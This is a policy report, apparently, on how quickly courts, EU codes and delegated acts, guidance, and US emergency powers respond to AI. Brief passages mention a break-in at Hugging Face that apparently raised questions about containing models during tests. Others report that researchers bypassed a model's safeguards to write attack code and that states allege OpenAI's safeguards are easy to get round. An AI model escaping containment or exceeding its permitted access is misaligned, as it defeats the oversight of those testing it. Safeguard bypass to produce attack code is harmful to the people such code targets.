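A plaintiff starts a case by filing a complaint. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that it would not have broken the law even if everything in the complaint were true. If the judge lets the case continue, the two sides gather evidence by demanding documents and questioning witnesses under oath. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where nobody disputes the important facts. Most cases settle or otherwise end before trial. The side that loses a judgment can appeal.

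The federal courts publish how old cases are when they end, but not how long each stage takes. The table below gives median ages in months from U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*, which covers the year to September 2025. The last four columns cover the district courts that handled the American cases in this section.

| When the case ended | All districts | Northern California | Southern New York | Delaware | Middle Florida |
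| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the court took any action | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| After court action, but before the pretrial stage | 18.8 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| During or after the pretrial stage | 15.9 | 15.0 | 14.1 | 21.0 | 14.7 |
| At trial | 30.7 | 36.9 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 24.2 |

The national figure of 18.8 months is misleading because one Florida district closed 148,428 cases that year, about 42% of the national total. Most of these cases came from mass litigation over military earplugs, and the median age of the district's closed cases was almost four years.

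The same problem affects the most quoted statistic, the median time from filing to the end of a civil case. It fell from 22.5 months in the year to June 2025 to 6.9 months a year later, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. The median time to a civil trial hardly changed over the same period, from 34.1 months to 33.7, so the fall does not mean that judges became three times as fast.

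Neither figure is a very good guide to how long a major AI case will take. The 6.9-month figure includes many simple disputes that settled early, and fewer than one case in 200 reaches trial.

An appeal adds about a year. Civil appeals other than prisoners' petitions took a median of 11.5 months from the notice of appeal to the final decision, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A*. In the year to June 2026, circuit medians ranged from 5.8 months in the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, to 15.9 months in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*.

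### Five AI disputes

In the table below, a substantive ruling is one that decides whether a claim can go ahead or succeed.

| Case | Filed | First substantive ruling | Days | Outcome or status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | 6 May 2020 | 29 March 2021: judge refuses to dismiss | 327 | Thomson Reuters wins on appeal, 29 September 2026; other claims remain |
| Getty v. Stability AI (UK) | January 2023 | 1 December 2023: judge lets disputed claims go to trial | About 320 | Stability AI wins most of the case, 4 November 2025; Getty receives permission to appeal one point |
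| New York Times v. OpenAI | 27 December 2023 | 26 March 2025: most claims survive | 455 | Still waiting for summary judgment in November 2026 |
| Authors v. Anthropic | 19 August 2024 | 23 June 2025: judge allows training on books but not keeping a pirated library | 308 | $1.5 billion settlement, September 2025 |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | 22 October 2024 | 21 May 2025: most claims survive | 211 | Parties agree to settle, January 2026 |

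The first four cases are about copyright. In the fifth, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide.

The median time to a first ruling was about 320 days, during which the time horizon of the best models would double roughly two to four times. These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so the figure is only a rough guide. A first ruling also may not settle much, since four of the five rulings only let claims continue.

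The startup Ross trained a legal search engine using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In 2023 the trial judge left the main copyright questions to a jury. He changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 11 February 2025 (Authors Alliance, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). The appeal court agreed 595 days later, more than six years after the suit began.

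By then the technology in the case was old. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) points out that Ross's system only returned passages from existing court opinions and was not generative AI. Ross was also trying to compete directly with Westlaw. The ruling therefore leaves room for argument about chatbots, which produce new text and mostly do not compete with a single source.

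The *Times* case could settle more, but it has taken longer. OpenAI released four main frontier models between the filing and the first ruling: GPT-4o in May 2024, o1-preview in September, the full o1 in December and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On 2 November 2026, 1,041 days after the *Times* sued, the publishers were still waiting for a decision on summary judgment (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). By then, OpenAI had released at least nine more such models. Even if the judge ruled in December 2026, an appeal at the Second Circuit's usual pace would last until about April 2028.

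The size of the dispute explains part of the delay. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. The court has grouped the *Times* case with suits by the *Daily News*, *The Intercept*, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis, and the publishers' joint brief against summary judgment runs to 76 pages, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

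This case remains relevant as new models come out because its central question is whether a company may train AI on articles without permission. The answer matters as much for GPT-6 as it did for GPT-4. A case about whether a particular model was safe would become outdated much faster.

### The suits of autumn 2026

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. In the same week as the eight states, private plaintiffs filed five more suits, including a proposed class action on behalf of minors (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

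The eight states' complaints also cite the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Iowa took the incident to court on day 95, without waiting for Congress or its own legislature to pass a new law. It still has to persuade a judge that existing law covers this kind of testing.

By 5 December these suits were 52 days old, so a timing study should treat them as right-censored. If they took as long as the median of the five earlier cases, the first substantive rulings would come around the end of August 2027. The states share lawyers but filed in separate state courts, each with its own timetable, so one ruling could easily come sooner. The courts could also disagree, which would leave OpenAI with different duties in different states until higher courts resolved the disagreement.

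### Injunctions within weeks

Because the damage might be done before a full trial ends, US courts can issue a temporary restraining order, sometimes within hours and without hearing the other side. An order issued without notice normally lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the other side and can last until the case ends.

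To get a preliminary injunction, the claimant must show that:

- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
- the balance of hardships favours it
- the order is in the public interest.

Anthropic met this test in 2026 in a dispute with the US Defense Department. The company had refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. On 4 March Anthropic received formal letters calling it a supply chain risk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

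Anthropic sued that month, and Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, 27 days after the president's announcement. She found for the company on all four parts of the test, according to Chambers, a legal publisher. The order did not require the department to buy anything from Anthropic, and Lin (2026) put it on hold for seven days. The government gave notice of appeal on the last day of the hold, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026).

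Anthropic had less success in a separate case, which it filed under a different procurement law in the appeals court in Washington on 9 March (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). On 8 April that court refused to pause the Pentagon's declaration, though it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". However, it agreed to hear the case quickly and set arguments for 19 May (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

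The final decisions also differed. Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August, six months after the president's announcement. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). But on 25 September a divided panel in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. An early injunction can protect a claimant while it waits, but it doesn't guarantee a complete win.

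Lin could decide quickly partly because the evidence was simple. The president and Hegseth had announced their measures in public posts, and a four-page memorandum contained the government's whole justification.

Someone who wanted to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model would have a much harder task. They would need to name a law that the release would probably break and show that serious harm was likely, not just possible. Experts disagree about many of the worst AI risks, so a judge might well find the evidence too weak. Elon Musk failed to meet this test when he asked a judge to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. The judge refused in March 2025, about three months after his request.

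### Whether liability works before a judgment

Critics of relying on courts argue that courts act only after harm and on outdated facts. The Garcia case supports the first claim. Garcia's son died in February 2024, she sued 237 days later, and the first ruling came 448 days after his death. Counting from the filing would leave out more than half of that time.

Supporters of liability reply that companies change their behaviour as soon as they expect to be sued. The authors' case against Anthropic is some of the best evidence for this. The judge found that Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books, then grew wary of training on them for legal reasons. In early 2024, months before the authors sued, it hired someone to obtain books by other means, and it went on to buy and scan printed copies. But Anthropic kept the pirated files, so the legal risk changed only part of what it did.

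The $1.5 billion settlement is weaker evidence of early influence, because it came after a ruling that exposed Anthropic to a trial over the pirated library. The company agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, although the law allowed up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to withdraw or retrain any model. Three days before the terms became public, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors, so it could afford the payment.

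Character.AI announced new safety features on the day Garcia sued. In November 2025, while the case was still pending, it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuit probably contributed to this, but the company also faced pressure from the Federal Trade Commission, which had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, and from California, which had passed a law on them in October.

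OpenAI made similar changes. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, 34 days after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. In August 2026, two months after Florida sued, it added ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections and parental controls (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Lawsuits and bad publicity usually arrive together, so it is hard to tell which prompted the changes. The eight states also allege that some of OpenAI's safeguards are easy to bypass, but no court has yet ruled on that claim.

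Earlier litigation against social media companies gives OpenAI a reason to take the states seriously. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, and almost three years later, in August 2026, the company agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Other companies can respond to that settlement without waiting to be sued themselves.

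Liability can also have too much effect. Ross stopped operating in January 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, before a judge had issued any substantive ruling. The appeal court eventually found that Ross had infringed, but a small company with a good defence could have run out of money in the same way.

On this evidence, the prospect of liability changes conduct early, mainly when the law is fairly clear and the victims can sue. It is a much weaker safeguard against catastrophe. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it little reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds its assets. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Victims of a catastrophe might also be unable to sue.

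### How lawsuits delay other institutions

Courts can also slow down a legislature or agency that has already acted. A judge may suspend a new rule while a challenge is pending, or strike it down, so that the institution has to start again.

California's law against deceptive AI-generated election material, AB 2839, took effect as soon as the governor signed it on 17 September 2024. Christopher Kohls, who had posted an AI-made parody of Kamala Harris, sued the same day. A federal judge blocked almost all of the law 15 days later, finding that it probably violated freedom of speech, and struck it down in August 2025. A study that measured response time up to the date a law's duties began to apply would count AB 2839 as a very fast response, although almost all of it was in force for only about two weeks.

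Federal agencies face the same risk. In April 2024 the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally. An appeals court suspended them before they took effect and struck them down in January 2025, 252 days after the commission adopted them.

Challenges to agency decisions take a median of 13.7 months in the federal appeals courts, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C*. Most of these cases are about immigration, so the figure is a poor guide to a dispute over a major AI rule. A lawsuit adds to the response latency only if a judge suspends the rule during the challenge or the agency loses. A suspension adds the whole length of the case, and a loss may send the agency back to the proposal stage.

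Lawsuits sometimes speed agencies up. People can ask a court to order an agency to finish an overdue rule, as they have done with several workplace safety standards. This works best when Congress has set a deadline that the agency has clearly missed. Without a deadline, judges usually give an agency a lot of freedom to decide what to work on first.

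## Codes of practice, guidance and delegated acts as faster routes

Legislators can avoid passing a new statute for every technical change by writing the main duties in general terms and leaving the details to other instruments. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control, but doesn't specify which tests to run. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the resulting framework as "easy and quick to adapt".

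These routes have a mixed record so far. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for the Commission in about nine months. But the Commission has been considering changing one number in the Act for more than 16 months, about twice as long as the EU took to pass the Digital Omnibus.

Four kinds of instrument fill in or update the Act:

- A **delegated act** is a binding rule by which the Commission changes or adds to parts of the Act that the legislators have specified.
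- An **implementing act** is a binding rule on how to apply the Act, for example the procedure for fining a company.
- A **code of practice** shows companies one way to meet their duties. They choose whether to sign it.
- **Guidelines** explain how the Commission reads the Act. They bind neither companies nor courts, though the Commission usually follows them itself, according to RTR's *Companion legislation*, an overview by the Austrian communications regulator.

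The original Act provided for eight delegated acts, nine implementing acts, nine sets of guidelines and two codes of practice, according to a count on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### Drafting the code for general-purpose models

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). In each round the experts published a draft, participants commented on it in writing and in meetings, and the experts revised it.

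| Date | Step | Day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening meeting | 0 |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 45 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 80 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 162 |
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline in the AI Act | 214 |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code | 283 |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply | 306 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties | 671 |

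The experts missed the deadline by 69 days. They produced three drafts in the first 162 days and then needed another 121 to finish. The time horizon of the best models would double one to three times in those 283 days. OpenAI alone released the full o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 while the experts were writing.

Companies had only 23 days between the final code and the start of the duties it explains. The European Commission therefore said it would not necessarily treat signatories that needed more time as breaking their commitments.

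A second code, on labelling AI-generated content, took slightly less time, at 217 days. Work began on 5 November 2025, and the Commission published the code on 10 June 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). Seven to nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate for another EU code, assuming legislators have already passed the statute it explains.

### Who signed, and what signing does

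The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. The list also includes none of the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

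The labelling code attracted far more signatories. More than 180 organizations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). But many more organizations produce AI-generated content than develop general-purpose models, so the higher total does not show that companies preferred the labelling code.

A company that refuses to sign the code still has the same duties under the Act. It has to show the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that it meets those duties in some other way. The Commission suggests that the company compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. It also warns that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

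The code can therefore affect a company that never signed it. The AI Office made its first information requests in August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, concludes from them that the office expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

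Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would, because the code creates no presumption of compliance (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. If it requested one now, and it took as long as the first standard for high-risk systems, companies could not rely on it until about May 2030. The code is likely to remain the main source of detail until then.

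### Revising the code

The AI Office has to review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. In two years, the time horizon of the best models would double roughly four to eight times. The office can propose an update sooner if the technology or the risks change. It would then invite the signatories to sign the new text, and any of them could decline.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the code in the 17 months since publication, even though the break-in at Hugging Face raised new questions about how developers contain models during tests. It has instead tried to clarify the existing text. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the code, and the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with safety and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety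 and copyright obligations* (2026).

In October the Commission also published a study of the code's Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out what companies should do first and includes a detailed checklist. It came out 475 days after the code, which is longer than it took to write the whole code. The study probably wasn't urgent, but a code that experts drafted quickly can still be slow to change.

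### How a delegated act works

The Commission's power to change the AI Act's computing threshold is a useful test of delegated acts, because the legislators expected the number to become outdated. Under Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The developer then has extra duties for models with systemic risk. The same article requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

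The European Commission's *Article 97* gives the procedure:

1. **Power.** The Act gives the Commission the power for five years from 1 August 2024. It renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.
2. **Preparation.** Officials draft the change and consult experts chosen by each member state. They usually also publish the draft for four weeks of public comment. The Act sets no time limit for this step.
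3. **Adoption.** The Commission adopts the act and immediately notifies Parliament and the Council.
4. **Objection.** Each of them has three months to object, and either can extend this to six. An objection from one is enough to block the act, but neither can rewrite it. If both say early that they will not object, the wait ends.
5. **Entry into force.** If nobody has objected, the Commission publishes the act and it takes effect.

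Parliament or the Council can also take the power away at any time, though acts already in force remain valid.

The wait after adoption is therefore normally three to six months, but the preparation can take much longer.

### Whether the Commission has changed the threshold

In July 2025 the Commission was planning to brief member states in September on updating the threshold, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). In October it announced a series of studies by outside experts, including one on training-compute thresholds (European Commission, *New JRC collection of external scientific reports*, 2025). In February 2026 the law firm Simmons & Simmons listed a delegated act on the threshold as tentatively scheduled for that year (*AI View*, 2026).

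But in April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). It does not seem to have adopted one since. According to RTR's undated overview, the Commission has not used any of its delegated powers under the Act. If so, the latency for this change already exceeds 493 days from the July 2025 report. Even if the Commission had adopted a new threshold on 5 December 2026, Parliament and the Council could have taken until March 2027 to consider it, or June with an extension.

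Disagreement about the new threshold may explain part of the delay. One reason to lower it is that better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power. But as computing gets cheaper, more companies pass the threshold with models well behind the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. A faster procedure does not settle such disputes, and governments can use it to relax rules as well as to tighten them.

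The lack of a fixed deadline for the threshold review may also matter. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed both the review and an implementing act on enforcement among the year's priorities. The Commission needed the implementing act because it would gain its enforcement powers on 2 August, and the act's rules took effect on 10 August, about six months after the note.

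The delay in updating the threshold matters less because the Commission can make decisions about individual models without a delegated act. It can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can release a model above the threshold from the extra duties if the developer shows that the model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission is worried about a specific model, it could therefore act sooner by designating that model than by changing the rule, but it first has to know enough about the model to justify the decision.

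### Guidance from the Commission and NIST

The Act does not set a numerical threshold for when a model counts as general-purpose, so many developers could not easily tell whether it applied to them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set one. They cover models that can generate language, or images or video from text, and were trained with more than 10^23 operations, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much computing power.

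The Commission opened a consultation on these guidelines on 22 April 2025 and published them on 18 July, 87 days later. This is the fastest first adoption of any instrument in this section, although the 87 days exclude any work officials did before the consultation. The guidelines still came only 15 days before the duties began.

Other guidance has been late. The Commission had to explain by 2 February 2026 which AI systems count as high-risk. It put drafts out for consultation on 19 May, 106 days after the deadline for the final version, according to the law firm Arendt's *AI Act*. Companies needed the guidelines less by then because the EU was about to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, but the delay shows that officials can be slow even when they need nobody else's approval.

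In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for companies. Congress told it to write a framework for managing AI risks, and NIST asked the public for information on 29 July 2021. After two full drafts, it published the framework on 26 January 2023, 546 days after the request and 57 days after ChatGPT's launch. Much of the framework applies to any AI system, but it says little about the particular risks of generative AI.

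NIST added a supplement on generative AI 18 months later, on 26 July 2024. President Biden had ordered it in October 2023 with a deadline of 270 days, and NIST took the full 270. Counted from ChatGPT's launch, the non-binding supplement took 604 days, while China's binding rules on generative AI took 258. Non-binding guidance can still be slow if nobody orders it or if its drafters consult widely.

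Guidance is also easy for a new government to change. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. An agency would normally have to repeat notice and comment to change a binding rule in the same way.

### Marchant's case for soft law

Codes of practice and guidance are forms of *soft law*, meaning norms that an authority cannot enforce directly. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant argues that governments should rely on soft law for AI because waiting for legislation would be irresponsible. He recalls that about 15 years earlier some people had insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology when he wrote.

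Marchant thinks that soft law is easier than legislation to try out and to abandon if it fails, and that it can apply across borders. It can also be partly enforced without a statute. For example, leading journals require stem cell researchers to show that they follow agreed standards before publishing their work. A court may hold a company liable for ignoring principles that the rest of its industry follows, and insurers can refuse to cover the company.

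Marchant's own evidence shows a serious weakness in soft law. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to make sure they delivered what they promised. Their database doesn't show how often the programmes changed what companies did. Marchant also concedes that companies follow guidelines more readily when they benefit, whereas following AI guidelines may mean giving up profits.

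Any signatory of the EU code can withdraw at any time, but the Act would still require it to meet the underlying duties and persuade the AI Office that it does. A company that left the White House accord would face no such legal duty, so the freedom to withdraw is a much stronger objection to the accord than to the code.

Another objection is that the industry helps to write its own rules. Independent experts drafted the EU code, but model developers took part in dedicated workshops with them. Campaign groups complained that this gave developers privileged access, while Meta thought the code asked too much of them. Regulators need technical knowledge that the companies have, and excluding the companies might produce rules that nobody could follow, like the accuracy duties in China's first draft. The industry's influence matters most when outsiders can't check whether companies keep their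 promises. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that several organizations sent EU leaders an open letter about this in November 2026. They wrote that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify it.

The statute itself is the hardest limit to get round. The code creates no new legal duties, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Delegated acts can change the law, but only the parts that the legislators chose. The Commission can use them to add to the list of high-risk uses of AI but not to the list of banned uses, so the EU needed the Digital Omnibus to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

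The exemption for research is also outside the Commission's delegated powers. If a court decided that the exemption covered dangerous tests of unreleased models, the Commission could ask companies to promise to report those tests, but it could not make reporting compulsory without Parliament and the Council. Soft law can help with such a gap while companies cooperate, but it is a poor safeguard when a company has a lot to gain from refusing.

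### Choosing an instrument

The choice of instrument depends first on whether the response has to bind companies that disagree with it. If it does, the regulator should check whether it already has the power to act. If it lacks that power, the legislature has to amend the statute, even if officials could write a code quickly. Voluntary instruments are better for technical details that most companies are willing to follow and that may change within months.

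| Instrument | Binding force | Speed of first adoption | Speed of revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance | None on companies | About 3 months for the EU's guidelines on general-purpose models, 9 to 18 for NIST's documents | At the issuer's discretion; NIST added its supplement after 18 months |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but backed by duties in the Act | 7 to 9 months | Review at least every 2 years; companies must sign again |
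| Implementing act | Binding | About 6 months from the priority list for the enforcement rules | Needs another implementing act |
| Delegated act | Binding | Preparation, then usually 3 to 6 months; over 16 months so far for the threshold | Needs another delegated act |
| Statute | Binding | 39 months for the AI Act | 8 months for the Digital Omnibus |

Each of these figures comes from one or two cases, and they are measured from different starting events, so small differences between them mean little. A regulator can also use two instruments for the same problem. For example, the Commission could publish guidance on a new test as soon as it was ready and prepare a delegated act in case companies ignored the guidance.

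## Emergency and expedited executive powers

A government that already has the right legal power can act on an AI model within hours. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, and Anthropic switched both off within hours. But the department relied on export law, which may not cover what it ordered. No US emergency power clearly covers a model still in training.

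### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic had launched the models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier, according to Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026). Another company then told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to write attack code. The department's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it blocked access for everyone.

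| Date in 2026 | Step | Day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June | The department sends the letter and Anthropic disables both models | 0 |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter | 4 |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government | 11 |
| 26 June | The department exempts some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | 14 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the licence requirement | 18 |

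The department used an "is informed" letter, with which it notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without notice and comment. This one would have lasted until the department replaced or withdrew it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The head of the department's export bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

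The department had used the same method for AI chips. It told Nvidia by letter on 26 August 2022 that the company needed a licence to sell its most advanced chips to China, and issued a general rule 42 days later. Parts of that rule took effect the day it was issued.

Chips are physical goods that cross a border. A Fable user sends a prompt to a server and gets an answer, while the model stays where it is. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that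 members thought existing law did not cover it.

The legal case for export controls is stronger for the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for such controls. But controlling the weights would hardly affect ordinary users, who never receive them, and could keep foreign researchers at Anthropic from fixing the problem that worried the government. Export rules generally no longer apply to weights once a developer has published them.

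### US emergency statutes

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or restrict transactions with a foreign link. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat, as National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs* (2026) explains. An order can take effect the day the president signs it. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but normally needs enough votes to override a veto.

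In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not let the president impose tariffs. By then the first tariffs had been in force for more than a year, because the lower courts had paused their own rulings against them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An unlawful emergency measure can therefore stay in force for many months.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would be a weak basis for stopping an American company from training a model in the United States, because the president would need to identify a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the transaction. The act also bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers or its published weights.

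The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other orders, support the production of essential goods and gather information from industry. In October 2023, President Biden used the information-gathering power to require companies to report on the training and safety tests of very large models (Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023)). About three months later, the White House said it had used the act to compel such reports. The Commerce Department never finished the rule that would have made the reporting permanent.

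Knowing about a training run does not give the government the power to stop it. The Defense Production Act's main powers are for getting companies to produce things, and Lawfare notes that a law designed for steel mills and tank factories fits awkwardly with a dispute about AI safeguards. The president might be able to slow a training run by allocating its computing power to defence work, but nobody has tested this.

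Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it. Those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and Congress then extended them to 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the few sections that never expire, and the power to gather information is not among them. An official who wanted to use the act to make AI developers report after September 2026 would first have to confirm that Congress had renewed it.

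*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) identifies these three laws as particularly promising for overseeing AI without new legislation, but concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need a new statute.

### Rules without prior comment

An agency can skip notice and comment if it finds, for "good cause", that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It then usually issues an interim final rule, which binds companies before the agency invites comments.

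GAO's 2026 study found that agencies rarely issued major rules without a proposal outside a crisis. They issued between two and ten this way in each year without a pandemic, compared with 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. Agencies expedited 55 rules in response to COVID-19 and cited good cause for 41 of them. The other 14 relied on laws in which Congress had told the Small Business Administration to skip the usual procedure for its loan programme.

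Agencies gave up some analysis to move this quickly. They reported the economic effects of only a third of their interim rules on COVID-19, compared with 93% of those issued before the emergency. The word "interim" can also be misleading, because agencies never issued final versions of 64 of the 116 interim rules in the study.

Courts read the good cause exception to prior public comment narrowly. In 2012 a federal appeals court struck down an Environmental Protection Agency rule that let an engine maker pay a penalty and keep selling truck engines that broke pollution limits. The agency had skipped prior comment to help one company, and the court saw no imminent threat to the environment, safety or national security. In 2004 the same court had accepted good cause for rules that let officials revoke the licences of foreign pilots who posed a security risk. Other courts have refused to let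 an agency claim urgency that its own delay created.

An agency that wanted to skip public comment on an AI rule would therefore need evidence of a specific danger, and would probably lose in court if it argued only that AI changes quickly. It would also need existing authority to regulate the activity, because the good cause exception removes a procedural step and adds no new authority.

### Powers in the EU and the United Kingdom

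The EU's AI Act gives the Commission three main powers over general-purpose models, each with its own conditions:

- **Demanding information (Article 91).** The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.
- **Evaluating a model (Article 92).** The AI Office must first consult a board of member-state representatives. It can evaluate a model if the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel.
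- **Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model (Article 93).** The Commission must consider this necessary and appropriate. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer binding commitments.

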